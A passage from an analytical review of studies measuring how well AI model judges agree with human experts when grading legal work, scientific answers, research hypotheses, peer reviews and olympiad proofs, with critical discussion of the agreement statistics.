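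These errors look systematic. In an earlier check that the levels were distinguishable, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent version to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. With the main experiment's roughly 17 sets of comparisons per task, a judge with 69 percent accuracy and independent errors would have a correct majority in about 95 percent of tasks, but GPT-5.4 put these two levels in the right order in 57 percent. The prompts for the two experiments may have differed in ways that affected accuracy. Still, GPT-5.4 probably preferred the lower-quality version consistently on some tasks, and more votes from the same judge would not correct that.

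### An intended order is not an attorney's verdict

How well a judge recovers the intended order does not measure how well it agrees with attorneys. Suppose the intended order, from worst to best, is intermediate, good, excellent. If the attorneys rank the levels good, intermediate, excellent and a judge ranks them intermediate, excellent, good, each ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the intended order, but the two have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. If the attorneys and the judge had both reversed the intended order, they would agree perfectly, but each would have a correlation of −1 with the intended order.

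The rubric results show a mild version of this. GPT-5.4's scores had a weak negative correlation with the intended order (−0.250) but a weak positive correlation with the attorneys' scores (0.200). The distinction matters less for comparisons because the attorneys' combined order was nearly the intended one, so GPT-5.4's agreement with the attorneys (0.375) is close to its success at recovering the intended order (0.421).

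Even the direct correlations compare rankings of three quality levels, each based on many judgments, so they are closer to system-level than item-level agreement. They don't measure how often a model and an attorney would choose the same output. GPT-5.4 and the attorneys judged the same pairs, so this rate would be easy to calculate, but *JUDGMENTBENCH* does not include it.

The study also doesn't measure how often attorneys agree with each other on comparisons, because the researchers generated 50 versions of each output and no two attorneys compared the same pair. The correlation of 0.908 is for the combined judgment of about 17 attorneys per task, and a single attorney would probably do much worse. In 206 cases, two attorneys did score the same output with a rubric. Their reliability was 0.442, well below the clinicians' 0.77 for suicide-risk conversations, though the two coefficients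 may not be directly comparable.

The most experienced attorneys may also have had a different idea of quality. Comparisons by the seven attorneys with at least 20 years' experience correlated at only 0.224 with the intended order, while those by the seven with 12 to 15 years correlated at 0.549 on a similar amount of data. Both figures are lower than 0.908 partly because they combine fewer votes, and the difference between groups this small could be due to chance. But if the difference is real, a judge that reproduced the intended order perfectly would often disagree with the most senior attorneys.

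GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the attorneys' comparisons more than the larger GPT-5.4 did. Small models also did surprisingly well in the Japanese and Chinese health studies, so a judge's general ability is a poor predictor of its agreement with experts. But with only 30 tasks, the order of the two GPT models could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated.

### Appeal judgments and legal search

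In appeals, the court's actual ruling serves as a partial answer key. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write Chinese appeal judgments based on the lower court's judgment and any new evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the judgments from 0 to 5 on four criteria, and four legal experts checked the scores on 50 randomly chosen cases.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement with the experts | Measure |
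|---|---|---|
| Predicted reversal | 0.452 | Cohen's kappa |
| Consistency with the actual ruling | 0.770 | Rank correlation |
| Legal reasoning | 0.710 | Rank correlation |
| Use of the law | 0.630 | Rank correlation |
| Consistency with the facts | 0.453 | Rank correlation |

The correlation is highest for the criterion on which the judge had the most help from its prompt, which required a score of 0 whenever the model's judgment affirmed a decision that the real court had reversed, or reversed one that the court had affirmed. Experts following the same rule would give many of the same zeros, which would raise the correlation. The lowest correlation, 0.453, is for the facts, where the judge had to check a long document for accuracy and for its treatment of new evidence. With 50 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65.

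The kappa for reversals, 0.452, is surprisingly low, since it should usually be easy to see whether a judgment affirms or reverses a decision. If the verdicts were evenly split, that kappa would mean agreement on about 73 percent of cases. Judgments that change only part of a decision may have caused some of the disagreement.

Yang and colleagues describe the agreement as robust, but they don't report how well the four experts agreed with each other on these scores. The kappa of 0.827 they give elsewhere is for labeling the dataset. DeepSeek-V3.2 also drafted those labels, including the summaries of new evidence, and experts reviewed only the roughly 5 percent it was least confident about. If it missed a fact when labeling a case, it could miss it again when judging an answer.

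In the Bloomberg study, Pradhan and colleagues report agreement between GPT-4o and human raters only for the relevance of search results. They then used GPT-4o to compare the written answers of two legal research systems on 117 queries, but they report no agreement figures for that task. They also report no agreement between human raters for either task.

GPT-4o rated one system's answers as more relevant, complete and correct than its competitor's. That system used GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company as the judge, to write its answers, while the competitor used an open-source model. The judge may therefore have been biased toward a related model. Any such bias was not uniform, because GPT-4o rated the competitor higher on readability and on avoiding unsupported statements. The first system also had better search, which could explain its higher ratings on the other criteria without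 any bias.

### Reasons for human-rights rulings

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested model judges on a narrower question. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. For ten cases, two automatic techniques then picked out the passages that most influenced the classifier. A legal expert, Expert A, separately selected passages from the same cases that supported the court's ruling.

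A different expert, Expert B, reviewed the resulting 30 sets of passages and decided whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to reach that finding. Three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B, answered the same questions. Their kappa with Expert B ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The highest value was Llama's on sufficiency, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.71. When examples of Expert B's own verdicts were added to the prompt, Gemma's kappa on sufficiency rose from −0.03 to 0.20 and Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

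These are poor results because many of the automatic selections were obviously useless. One consisted of fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an". Expert B rejected 16 of the 20 automatic selections on both questions, so a judge that rejected every automatic selection without reading it would have matched Expert B on at least 80 percent of them. The always-pick-the-model rule would match the contracts professors in much the same way.

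The results can't show how much of the disagreement was due to model error. Four legal experts developed the guidelines over twelve practice cases, but only Expert B assessed the final 30 sets. Another lawyer might also have disagreed with some of Expert B's verdicts, and without a second assessment there is no figure for agreement between lawyers to compare with Llama's 0.40. Namazov and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are not yet reliable enough to judge legal material, but the three they tested date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

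## Answers about the scientific literature and research ideas

SciArena is a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote between two model-written answers. A judge therefore can't match their votes just by preferring model-written answers, as it could with the contracts professors. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that researchers mostly agreed about which answer was better, but model judges predicted their votes poorly.

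### Researchers' votes on cited answers

One SciArena user asked about the current challenges in characterizing large RNA molecules for use in therapies. For each question, SciArena collects 30 relevant passages from scientific papers and gives them to two randomly chosen models, which each write an answer with citations. It removes bold text, bullet points and similar formatting from the answers because it can influence votes. The user then picks an answer, declares a tie or rejects both. Ties and rejections make up 11 percent of the 20,832 votes.

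SciArena began with 102 voters in engineering, healthcare, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. All were graduate students, so they were about as senior as the MT-Bench labelers, but SciArena's users choose their own questions. The site is also open to the public. Team members reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and considered 9 percent of them wrong.

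To check reliability, a second researcher with a similar background voted on 400 of the comparisons. The two researchers gave the same verdict 82 percent of the time, and agreement ranged from 78 percent in the humanities and social sciences to 87 percent in healthcare. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for verdicts that are close but not identical, was 0.76. If these comparisons had the same mix of verdicts as the whole collection, ordinary kappa would be about 0.70.

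Voters who saw a comparison again after at least two weeks changed their verdict 6 percent of the time, while they disagreed with a colleague on 18 percent of comparisons. Unless they remembered their earlier votes, most disagreement between researchers probably comes from stable differences of opinion rather than carelessness.

### How well model judges predict the votes

SciArena-Eval tests judges on 2,000 of these votes, excluding ties. Half are for the first answer and half for the second, so a judge that always picks the same position scores 50 percent. The table shows how often some of the judges matched the vote, along with three points of comparison.

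| Rater | Match with the vote (%) |
|---|---|
| Second researcher (separate check) | 82 |
| o3 | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 64.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.2 |
| Always picking the higher-rated model | about 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 60.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.5 |
| Guessing | 50 |

The earlier formula for the ceiling gives a rough estimate of the judges' accuracy. If errors are independent, researchers who agree 82 percent of the time are each right 90 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, o3's 65.1 percent agreement means it was right about 69 percent of the time, and Maverick was right about 59 percent. A perfect judge would match 90 percent of the votes, so noise in the votes is not the main reason for the low scores.

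The "higher-rated model" row is an estimate based on SciArena's leaderboard, which rates models by their wins and losses. Two models on it typically differ by about 80 points, which gives the better one roughly a 62 percent chance of winning an untied vote. Always picking the higher-rated model, without reading either answer, would do about as well as GPT-4.1. This method has the advantage of using information about which model wrote each answer and how people voted on other questions. Still, even o3, which read both answers, beat it by only about three percentage points.

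Maverick scored lowest of the 14 judge setups tested on SciArena, which has no weaker, human-written answers to reject. This casts more doubt on its apparent success with the contracts professors.

The results contrast just as sharply with MT-Bench, where GPT-4 matched humans on 85 percent of untied comparisons, even though two humans agreed about as often there as on SciArena. Part of the difference is that MT-Bench has more lopsided pairs and the 85 percent excludes GPT-4's ties. But if close pairs fully explained the difference, the SciArena researchers should have disagreed more with each other too.

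The newest model with published SciArena-Eval results as a judge seems to be GPT-5, from August 2025. Ai2, the research institute that hosts SciArena, had already announced a score of 65.1 percent for o3 that summer, so GPT-5 did not raise the top score. Current models may do better, but the results so far don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next.

### What the researcher knows and the judge doesn't

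The judge's prompt contains the question, the two answers, and an instruction to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the use of citations. It doesn't include the cited passages, and the judge cannot look them up. The voter knows the field, may have read some of the cited papers, and knows why they asked the question.

One user asked for the difference between LCOE and LCOA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained that the first is the levelized cost of electricity and the second the levelized cost of ammonia. The answer was clear and detailed, but the user meant the levelized cost of abatement, the cost of avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide emissions. A judge given only the question is unlikely to notice this mistake.

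In another case, an answer about how scientists collaborated during the pandemic cited a study of how American emergency managers prepared for hurricanes. Voters seem to notice problems like this. In an analysis of 3,000 votes, citations that supported an answer's claims raised its chances of winning, and irrelevant or contradictory citations reduced them by about as much. A judge that can't see the cited passages has to guess which citations support the claims.

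The user's private intentions cannot explain most of the gap, because the second researcher in the reliability check had not asked the question either and still matched the vote 82 percent of the time. Knowledge of the field and access to sources are more likely explanations. Giving a judge the retrieved passages would help separate the two, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### Research reports on which experts barely agree

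*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favorable result. It describes a system that suggests unusual research directions in AI. An automated pipeline based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned some of these suggestions, and others from competing methods, into small experiments and wrote reports on them. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs and judged which was better.

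To check GPT-5.5's judgments, the researchers recruited 50 people online who had a graduate degree and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert on 68 percent of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 58 percent. GPT-5.5 also agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

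GPT-5.5's 68 percent is close to o3's 65 percent on SciArena. GPT-5.5's score looks far better only because the experts in its study agreed with each other much less. The table uses the same formula for both studies.

| | SciArena-Eval (%) | Research reports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge matches an expert | 65.1 | 68 |
| Two experts match | 82 | 58 |
| Implied accuracy of an expert | 90 | 70 |
| Best possible match with an expert | 90 | 70 |
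| Implied accuracy of the judge | 69 | 95 |

I would not take the 95 percent seriously. The margin of error on the 68 percent runs from 54 to 80 percent. At the lower end, the judge would be right only 60 percent of the time, and the upper end is above the 70 percent that a perfect judge could reach. With only ten pairs, the experts' 58 percent is also hard to distinguish from the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. If the experts were guessing, we could learn nothing about the judge from their votes.

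Careless reading can have the same effect. Suppose half the experts read the reports carefully and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other half choose at random. On average, an expert is right 70 percent of the time, so two experts match on 58 percent of comparisons, as in the study. A judge only as accurate as the careful experts would match the average expert on 66 percent, so it would seem to beat the experts by 8 points. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but a low expert-expert figure doesn't by itself show that the reports were hard to compare.

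### Hypotheses rated by the authors of the original papers

A much larger study covers research ideas, but it doesn't directly measure how well experts agree. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 models the central puzzle and background of recent papers, without the papers' own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. The papers' authors then each rated five of these new hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

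Three judges from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, rated the hypotheses with the same rubric. None of their scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any dimension, even though o4-mini Deep Research could search the literature. The judges gave almost everything a moderately high score, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely changed this.

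The researchers also tested whether the judges could identify which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The o4-mini judge was correct on 55 percent of pairs for probability, 43 percent for novelty and 41 percent for feasibility. The last two figures are below chance, probably because the judge often gave both hypotheses the same score, which never counted as correct. Forcing it to choose might have raised both figures to about 50 percent, which would still be poor.

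The scientists' ratings were partly predictable, however. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on some of them, and it predicted 62 to 69 percent of the remaining preferences in biology, depending on the dimension. As with the small model trained on Chinese physicians' verdicts, training on experts' judgments helped more than general ability did.

The researchers compare these results with the 61 percent agreement between peer reviewers at scientific conferences. But those reviewers assessed finished papers, and only one scientist rated each hypothesis. Authors are also not neutral about ideas based on their own work. They considered hypotheses more probable when the hypotheses resembled their own, so a judge could disagree with an author and be right.

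### Scientific laws with something to check against

Judges did much better in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. In one part of this benchmark, models look for a formula that fits scientific data, and GPT-5.4-mini, which can run the formula as code, checks it against a list of requirements, such as never giving a negative value. In another part, the judge sees the correct formula and uses a five-level scale to rate how much of its structure a model has recovered.

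On the formula's structure, the judge's kappa with the experts' combined verdict was 0.84, the same as the average for pairs of experts. On the list of requirements, it was 0.82, compared with 0.87 for pairs of experts. Because the combined verdict is easier to match than a single expert's, the judge was probably somewhat worse than an expert at checking requirements. Although it is a small model, it was still far better than any judge of hypotheses or literature answers.

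The sample also made agreement easier to measure, because the researchers chose formulas evenly from those the judge had scored high, medium and low, so no single verdict dominated. But the main difference from SciArena is that whether a formula can go negative has a definite answer, which code can often find, much as a reference answer settles many questions in proof grading. A judge on SciArena had to decide which of two plausible answers would be more useful to a researcher.

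### Models as peer reviewers

A peer reviewer has to find the important problems in a paper without a list of what to look for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared model and human reviewers on 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro read the same manuscripts as the original reviewers, along with any code and supplementary files, and each wrote up to five criticisms per paper.

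Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and model reviews. They decided whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The first two columns of figures below are based on their ratings, and the third comes from a model judge.

| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Correct, significant and well supported (%) | Same, by model judge (%) |
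|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 48.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 | 53.4 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 36.2 | – |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer of each paper but raised more significant issues. Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five criticisms as a handicap for the models. I think it more likely helped them, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the typos and small suggestions that lower a human's average. The models also had to support each criticism with quotations, while the human reviewers did not have to. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6 percent of papers.

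*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) also found that people like model reviews. Respondents to an optional survey at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This is compatible with the table, since GPT-5.2's accuracy is about halfway between the best and worst human reviewers'. But people who choose to answer a survey may not be typical.

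Only 25.8 percent of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper, and 27.1 percent appeared in a model's review. By this measure, a model agrees with a human reviewer about as well as a second human does. The models were much more similar to each other. About 21 percent of the possible pairings of criticisms from two models made the same point, compared with about 3 percent for two humans. The opinions of three models are therefore much less independent than those of three scientists.

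Some of the models' mistakes came from not knowing a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its analysis, but a physicist pointed out that CERN normally keeps these internal. In other cases, a model wrongly reported that something was missing from the paper. But the models often checked the authors' code, which one scientist admitted he or she rarely had time to do.

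Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could rate the criticisms in place of the scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 87.9 percent of verdicts about correctness, while two experts agreed with each other on 85.8 percent. For verdicts about evidence, the model agreed with the experts on 85.6 percent and two experts agreed with each other on 88.0 percent. The researchers concluded that the judge was at or near the human level.

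These percentages are high mainly because the experts approved of most criticisms. The kappa between experts was only 0.28 on correctness and 0.12 on evidence. Together, these figures imply that the experts rated about 89 percent of criticisms as correct and 93 percent as well supported. A judge that always approved would match an expert about that often, which is more often than Claude or the second expert did. When one expert judged a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36 percent of the time.

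The last column of the table comes from a benchmark that replaces the scientists with a model judge and covers 78 of the 82 papers. The judge ranks the three models in the same order as the scientists did, but it approves of 89 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists approved of 60 percent. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro also grows from 10 points to 36. The benchmark may have used newly generated reviews, which could account for some of these differences but probably not most of them. Anyone relying on the judge would correctly identify GPT-5.2 as the best of the three but greatly overestimate the quality of its reviews.

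## Olympiad proofs

Graders at a mathematics olympiad, unlike peer reviewers, have a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigns points to each step, so two experts usually give a proof similar grades. Model judges rank proof-writing systems much as experts do, but they often give high marks to individual incorrect proofs that look right.

### How graders score a proof

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its American equivalent, the USAMO, each written proof earns 0 to 7 points. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a gap in one can invalidate everything that follows. One 2025 USAMO problem was to prove that, for every large enough odd number n, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than a given number d. A contestant who gets the base-2n representation wrong also loses points for later steps about the size of the digits. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*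 (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reports that most proofs earn either 5 to 7 points, for an essentially correct solution, or 0 to 2.

Ordinary kappa gives no credit for near misses, so studies of proof grading often use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It squares the difference between the two grades, so large mistakes count much more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between two graders' grades for the same proof. Dₑ is the average squared difference if the same grades were paired at random.

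Suppose an expert gives five proofs a 0 and five a 7. Judge A matches the expert on nine but gives a 7 to a proof the expert gave a 0. Dₒ is then 49/10 = 4.9. With random pairing, half the pairs would differ by 7 points, so Dₑ is 24.5 and QWK is 0.80. Judge B gives a 1 for every 0 and a 6 for every 7. Dₒ is 1, Dₑ is (1 + 36)/2 = 18.5, and QWK is 0.95. Ordinary kappa is 0.80 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B, which never gives the expert's exact grade.

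### Proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on Trojan-Bench, a collection of 48 solutions to the six USAMO problems from 2025. They started from correct solutions, picked a target grade at random for each, and planted errors that should lower the solution to that grade. Most of the errors were logical gaps or misapplied theorems. They left the rest of each proof intact, so the faulty solutions read much like correct ones.

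Two experts graded the solutions independently, and the QWK between their grades was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58 percent of the time and were within a point 85 percent of the time. All 20 models had a QWK below 0.76. The table shows some of them, with each model's grade for a solution averaged over 16 attempts. "Excess" is how many points too high the grades were on average.

| Grader | QWK with reference and scheme | Excess | QWK with neither | Excess |
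|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.76 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 1.33 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 1.83 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 3.06 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

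The experts probably agreed better than their published QWK of 0.76 suggests, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be less close to them than it looks. The root-mean-square difference between the experts' grades was 1.09 points, compared with 1.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the experts' Dₒ was about 1.2. The models' results imply that Dₑ is about 10 for two graders whose grades vary as much as the experts' did. The experts' QWK would then be about 0.88, which fits their correlation of 0.89. The published 0.76 may be an average over the six problems, since grades vary less within a problem, which tends to lower QWK.

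The newest models tested date from spring 2026, so later ones might do better. The researchers also left out Claude Opus 4.6 because they had used it to write a second set of faulty proofs.

No model scored above 0.53 when given neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. Providing both helped the stronger judges but hurt GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5. One geometry proof received a human grade of 2. Without the scheme, Kimi K2.5 found several false or unsupported claims in the proof and gave it 1.9 points on average, but with the scheme it gave 7 points in all 16 attempts. The scheme gave credit for proving that a certain point was the center of a circle, and Kimi accepted the solution's claim to have proved this.

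Ospanov and colleagues explain that a marking scheme describes a correct proof, so a wrong proof that uses the same theorems in the same order appears to match it line by line. They say larger models avoid this problem. However, giving GPT-5 the reference solution and marking scheme also raised its grades by 1.6 points on average, from 0.6 below the experts' grades to 1.0 above them. Its agreement with the experts still improved, because its grades rose and fell more closely with theirs.

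Planted errors seem to be unusually hard to grade. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B had a QWK of 0.36 on the planted errors but 0.80 on a separate collection of proofs written by language models, with a reference and scheme in both cases. The mix of grades may also differ between the two collections. Trojan-Bench is therefore a better guide to how judges handle deceptive proofs than ordinary ones.

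### A grader that argues for every grade

Taking a majority vote over several runs of a judge barely helps if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Gemini 3 Pro gave most of the 48 solutions the same grade in all 16 attempts. Ospanov and colleagues therefore designed MABGrader, which makes the model consider every possible grade.

The model first writes eight arguments, one for each grade from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge of these arguments and rates how fair each one is, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. To decide which argument to rate next, the program uses a method for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. After rating each argument once, it picks the grade with the highest value of

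average rating + c √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the round number, N is how many times the model has already rated that grade's argument, and c is 0.25. The second term is a bonus for arguments with few ratings. In round 12, an argument with one earlier rating gets a bonus of 0.56, and an argument with three gets 0.32. The program therefore concentrates on promising grades but still returns to others whose low ratings may have been due to chance. After 16 ratings it chooses the best-supported grade, or the lower grade if there is a tie.

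Compared with a majority vote of 16 ordinary attempts, this raised QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.28 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, below the 0.69 it reached by averaging its 16 ordinary grades. The three models that gained more had all been too lenient, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already too strict.

One solution to a problem about dividing cupcakes set up its graph incorrectly and then applied a valid theorem to it. The human grade was 0. In its ordinary grading attempts, Gemini 3 Pro took points off for the setup but gave full credit for the later steps, and its grades averaged 5.25. The argument for a 0 was that applying the theorem to an incorrect graph was meaningless, and MABGrader gave the solution a 0.

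Another success depended on the rule that the lower grade wins a tie. The human grade for the proof was 5, but Gemini 3 Pro had given it 7 every time because it dismissed an algebra error as a typo. When it rated the arguments for each grade, it gave full marks to the arguments for both 5 and 7, so the proof received a 5. Ospanov and colleagues defend the rule by saying that professional graders withhold credit when a proof is ambiguous. But the rule would not correct a judge that is already too harsh.

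Most of the improvement comes from arguing for every grade rather than from the bandit formula. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating all eight arguments five times each gave a QWK of 0.56, almost the same as MABGrader's 0.57. The formula's advantage is reducing the number of ratings from 40 to 16.

### Why average grades look better than single grades

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and grading guidelines. It scores each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, while human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

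The grader's average grades for 14 public systems had a correlation with the experts' of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, which Google developed on the way to its gold-medal result at the 2025 IMO, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

These are system-level figures. To compare individual grades, Luong and colleagues made a confusion matrix for 840 solutions, which counts how often each human verdict occurred with each grader verdict. The grader most often confused worthless solutions with those that made some progress. They also describe two more serious kinds of error.

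- **Missed logical errors.** One solution started from two true facts about positive numbers x, y, z and t: that 2(x + y + z + t) is at least xyzt, and that it is at least 8 times the fourth root of xyzt. It concluded that 8 times the fourth root is at least xyzt. This doesn't follow. If x is 20 and the others are 1, both facts hold, but the conclusion says that 16.9 is at least 20. The human grade was 0, but the grader accepted the step.
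- **Harshness toward unusual proofs.** A geometry solution took a different route from the reference. Its key lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but adding the condition made it easy to prove. The expert gave the solution 6 points and the grader gave it 0.

A simple calculation shows how mistakes this large can coexist with a correlation of 0.93. The experts' averages for the 14 systems on the advanced problems ran from 0.2 to 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.16. Suppose the grader's error on each proof is random, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Over 30 problems, the error in a system's average shrinks to 2.5 / √30 = 0.46 points. The correlation between the two sets of averages would then be

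√(1.16² / (1.16² + 0.46²)) = 0.93.

A grader that is typically off by two points or more on a single proof could therefore produce the published correlation. Much of that correlation would come from Google's gold-medal model, which scored far above the other systems. Without it, the same random errors would give a correlation of about 0.84. About a third of the time, they would also reverse the order of two systems whose true averages are 0.3 points apart.

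Luong and colleagues report that the grader tends to give too many points, so its errors are not purely random. But correlation does not reveal a constant excess either.

The researchers also tested models on 1,000 single solutions, which experts had sorted into four categories of roughly equal size. The most accurate model, o3, picked the right category 54 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. The models had no reference solutions or guidelines in this test, so the switch to single proofs isn't the only reason for the low scores. Luong and colleagues used human grades for their main results and recommend using the automatic grader in addition to human checking.

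MathArena tests models on recent competitions. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), it graded the 2026 USAMO with a partly automatic process built around several model judges, because a single judge's biases can distort comparisons. For the 2025 Putnam competition, the official jury graded the models' solutions.

### Rejecting a proof and giving partial credit

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) showed in *REFGRADER* that models are much better at recognizing an incomplete proof than at scoring it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade model-written solutions to 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, after removing most of those that human judges had given a 0. Given only the problem and the solution, Gemini separated nearly perfect proofs from the rest quite well, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to solutions that had made no progress.

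Gemini's grades had a QWK of 0.36 with the human grades and were within a point of them only 32 percent of the time. A program that gave every proof the most common grade would have been within a point 56 percent of the time. The researchers point out that one error is enough to show that a proof is incomplete. Fair partial credit requires the judge to estimate how far the attempted approach is from a full solution, which is hard if it can't complete that approach itself.

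The grader RefGrader groups known solutions by approach and finds the group closest to the proof being graded. It breaks a solution from that group into its main steps, divides the 7 points among them, and grades the proof. Adding only a similar reference solution raised quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) from 0.36 to 0.42. The full process raised it to 0.67, or to 0.73 when points were given for intermediate results that the proof established. In this study, the marking scheme therefore helped much more than the reference solution did.

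This seems to conflict with the Trojan-Bench result, where the reference and scheme made some judges far too lenient. One likely reason is that the planted-error proofs follow the reference solution, so they match the scheme even where they are wrong. RefGrader also has the model look for errors and for contradictions with the reference before it awards points. Nobody has run RefGrader on Trojan-Bench to test this.

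Inexpensive judges may be enough if the verdict is only pass or fail. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference proof and a marking scheme for 200 of the solutions that Google's experts had graded. Three inexpensive open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the human pass/fail verdicts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at as little as a hundredth of the cost, though a sample of 200 could miss a gap of a few percentage points. A majority vote of the three did no better than the best one alone.

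### Proofs that a program can check

Agreement between judges and experts doesn't matter when a proof is written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier theorems, so a proof with a gap fails however convincing it looks.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Experts spent two months checking the proof Andrew Wiles presented in 1993 before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean version of a later, simplified proof in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate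 theorems. Lean checked all of it, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that it contains no placeholders for unproved steps.

Lean can't grade an olympiad solution the same way. It gives no partial credit, and whoever translates a written proof into Lean must fill in every step the author skipped. The translator may repair a mistake in the process, so a valid Lean proof shows that the theorem is true but not that the original solution deserved 7 points.

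Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. If a typo had limited Fermat's theorem to odd values of a, b and c, the theorem would follow in one line from the fact that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and Lean would accept that proof. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its formal statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. If a new theorem has no existing formal statement to compare with, an expert has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

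## Work products from many occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare models' work products with those of human professionals, because no program can check a sales forecast or a stage plan the way Lean checks a proof. OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons. This grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. On a later benchmark that tests whether particular figures and fields are right, both agreement rates are above 95 percent.

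### Comparing two work products

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One task for audio technicians is to make a one-page plan of a touring band's stage that shows where every microphone and monitor goes and includes numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

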